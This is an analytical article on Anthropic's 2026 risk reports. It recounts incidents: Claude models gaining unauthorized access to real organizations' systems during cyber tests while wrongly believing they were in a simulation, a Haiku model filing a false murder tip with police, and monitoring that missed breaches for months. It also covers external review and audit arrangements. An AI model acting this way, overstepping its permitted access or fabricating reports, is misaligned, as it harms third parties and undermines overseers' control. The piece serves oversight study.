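When Anthropic deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, their misbehaviour was obvious. It therefore seems reasonable to expect that someone would notice if ordinary training produced the same fault. But Anthropic became less confident in this reasoning after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because nobody had deliberately trained those agents to attack outsiders.

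Context-dependent misalignment is harder to rule out, because the alignment assessment may never create the situation that triggers it. Anthropic accepts that its evidence is weaker here and relies on the models' limited abilities. That defence won't hold for long if each new model is more capable.

Anthropic monitors the models it uses internally to catch harmful behaviour early enough to stop it. Its argument for relying on monitoring assumes that a misaligned model would try to cause harm more than once, that some attempts would occur where Anthropic is watching, that the company would notice at least one, and that it would then act in time. If monitoring had a 50% chance of detecting each attempt, independently of the others, it would have a 97% chance of detecting at least one of five. Anthropic makes a separate argument for irreversible harms, where noticing the second attempt may be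 too late.

### Why the rating rose

Anthropic's risk ratings had been rising slowly before August. After its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests. The one for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 at first gave the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in its body. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on June 25. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, the rating for that model is again "very low", but higher than before Mythos Preview.

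The August report, published before Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, raised the rating to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", according to The Next Web. But it wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. Senior people at the company argued on both sides.

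This was sensible, because an argument that every known part of a risk is small should lose credibility when something unexpected happens. But people chose the more cautious word after considering the argument and the news, not by multiplying the factors. Different senior staff could have kept "very low" on the same evidence, so an outsider should not give much weight to one step on this scale.

### The breaches during cybersecurity tests

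On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with the company's evaluation partner, they were connected to the internet. The models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

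Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, but a run without internet access could not have led to a breach, so the rate among runs with access would be more useful. According to the headline of *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026), two of the three victims had not noticed.

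The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that by September the count had risen to four and Anthropic had searched 481 million transcripts. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* adds details from the company's October filing for a share offering. The sessions involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one, a model gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had worked with other agents, pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight.

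These findings support part of the safety argument, since the models apparently had no hidden aim, but they weaken another part. In its September assessment, Anthropic identified "recklessness", a tendency to keep working on a task even when doing so could cause harm. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. This reverses the usual worry about evaluation awareness, since the model did harm because it wrongly believed it was in a test. Operators should therefore be wary of telling an agent that its actions have no real effects.

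The delay in finding the breaches weakens the claim about safeguards. The earliest breach occurred in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced its own failure, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Casar. The long sessions gave the company plenty of opportunity to detect the breaches, but it found them only when it searched for them.

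The UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, with its cyber safeguards switched off. This makes it harder to blame the July cases on the misconfiguration alone. Anthropic had not yet examined the institute's transcripts when it published the August report, so the new rating did not fully take them into account.

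According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic first told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later withdrew from that position. The models' recklessness can also be part of the explanation. The misconfiguration gave them access, and their recklessness determined what they did with it. Anthropic has suspended some of these evaluations and some higher-risk training environments, which limits the models' access until it can reduce their recklessness.

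### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model than Mythos 5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in the department's form as someone who might have seen a person matching a description. A spam filter caught the message, so no detective spent time on it.

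Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not forbidden submitting forms in general. When rules only list what is forbidden, the model may do anything else, including things their author overlooked. Under least privilege, the model would have been allowed to submit forms only to pages built for the exercise.

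According to the police account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic ended the automated process and added a check to future tests.

The case has little bearing on the claim about catastrophic misalignment, since Haiku 4.5 was not pursuing any goal and the harm was slight. But it does show that another 72-day gap could occur in work that nobody considered dangerous. It also shows that a good score on one test is limited evidence about other behavior. Haiku 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail test, but that test was not meant to cover inventing evidence for the police.

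### Gaps in the reports

The August report also corrects the February risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on platforms that outside contractors used to rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's later search found no clearly concerning misuse. The February report had not considered these platforms, and the company has raised its rating of the chemical and biological risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

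In a separate case, a few contractors obtained a credential and used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off their access the same day. Nobody took model weights or customer data. Because these insiders were human, the routes to harm described in the misalignment section would not have helped anyone find them.

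The gap in the filters matters for claim 7, that Anthropic has thought of enough routes, because the company itself concluded that the gap made other, similar problems more likely. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report also includes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A report deserves more trust for admitting such things, but each admission is also evidence that the previous report was incomplete.

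Before publication, Anthropic asked the copy of Mythos 5 with access to Slack and code to check whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. Its 24-minute review described the misalignment section as largely faithful, but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also noted that a mechanism for keeping evaluations out of training data had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had redacted an incident that was among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published without the incident.

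The criticisms are useful because staff can check them against the records, but the praise is much less useful because Mythos 5 was one of the models being assessed.

### What METR could see

Outside reviewers have mostly accepted Anthropic's overall risk ratings while disputing some of the reasoning. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material. In February 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, with access to five passages withheld from the public and results from its own tests of the model. It agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak (METR, 2026). It then reviewed a revised version from March, according to its summary (METR, 2026).

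The sharpest disagreement was about a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's usual tests had become too easy to measure progress, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not readily replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the survey did not adequately support the rating. Staff can give a useful opinion, but they work for the company whose model they are judging. The problem continued with Model 2, for which Anthropic wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment" because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

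METR's review of the August misalignment section drew on a narrower range of material than its February review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. According to Thezvi's summary, they questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

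That is good conduct, but a reviewer who reads only the report can find a weak argument much more easily than a missing fact. Anthropic left the contractor platforms out of the February report, so the reviewers could not have discovered them by reading it. Members of Congress have had even less information. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published a letter dated August 10 complaining that Anthropic had not released the logs of the three breaches, and the later letter asks the company to publish METR's findings on the breaches in full.

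### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

One remedy is to have outside specialists work inside a developer instead of reading its finished reports. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting such embedded evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to their review before Anthropic announced its terms for embedded evaluators, and they did not have the access those terms describe. They expect different terms for future work.

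With wider access, METR and Redwood Research found previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, which they could not have found by reading a risk report. METR had also run a pilot that assessed whole companies instead of single models. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarises that pilot, which covered agents in use inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Assessing whole companies suits insider risk better, because a gap in a company's controls affects every model used there.

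Embedded evaluators would see the most, but they would also depend heavily on the company hosting them. A company that admits them voluntarily can end the arrangement, and evaluators may become reluctant to embarrass staff they share an office with. The right to publish without the company's consent would help them more than additional access to its systems.

The White House accord that Anthropic and five other companies signed on September 29 calls for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. An outside auditor who reports to a board may find it easier to be blunt. But the accord is voluntary, and President Trump's description of it as "morally binding" doesn't make it enforceable. Under an older arrangement, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can also demand an outside audit of the risk reports. It had not done so when the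 August report came out.

Illinois will require audits by law from 2028, so a developer will not be able to drop them when they become awkward, as it could under the other arrangements. The main drawback is that 2028 is late, given that Anthropic's rating changed within three weeks in the summer of 2026. By then, the models that Illinois auditors examine will be several generations newer than Mythos 5.
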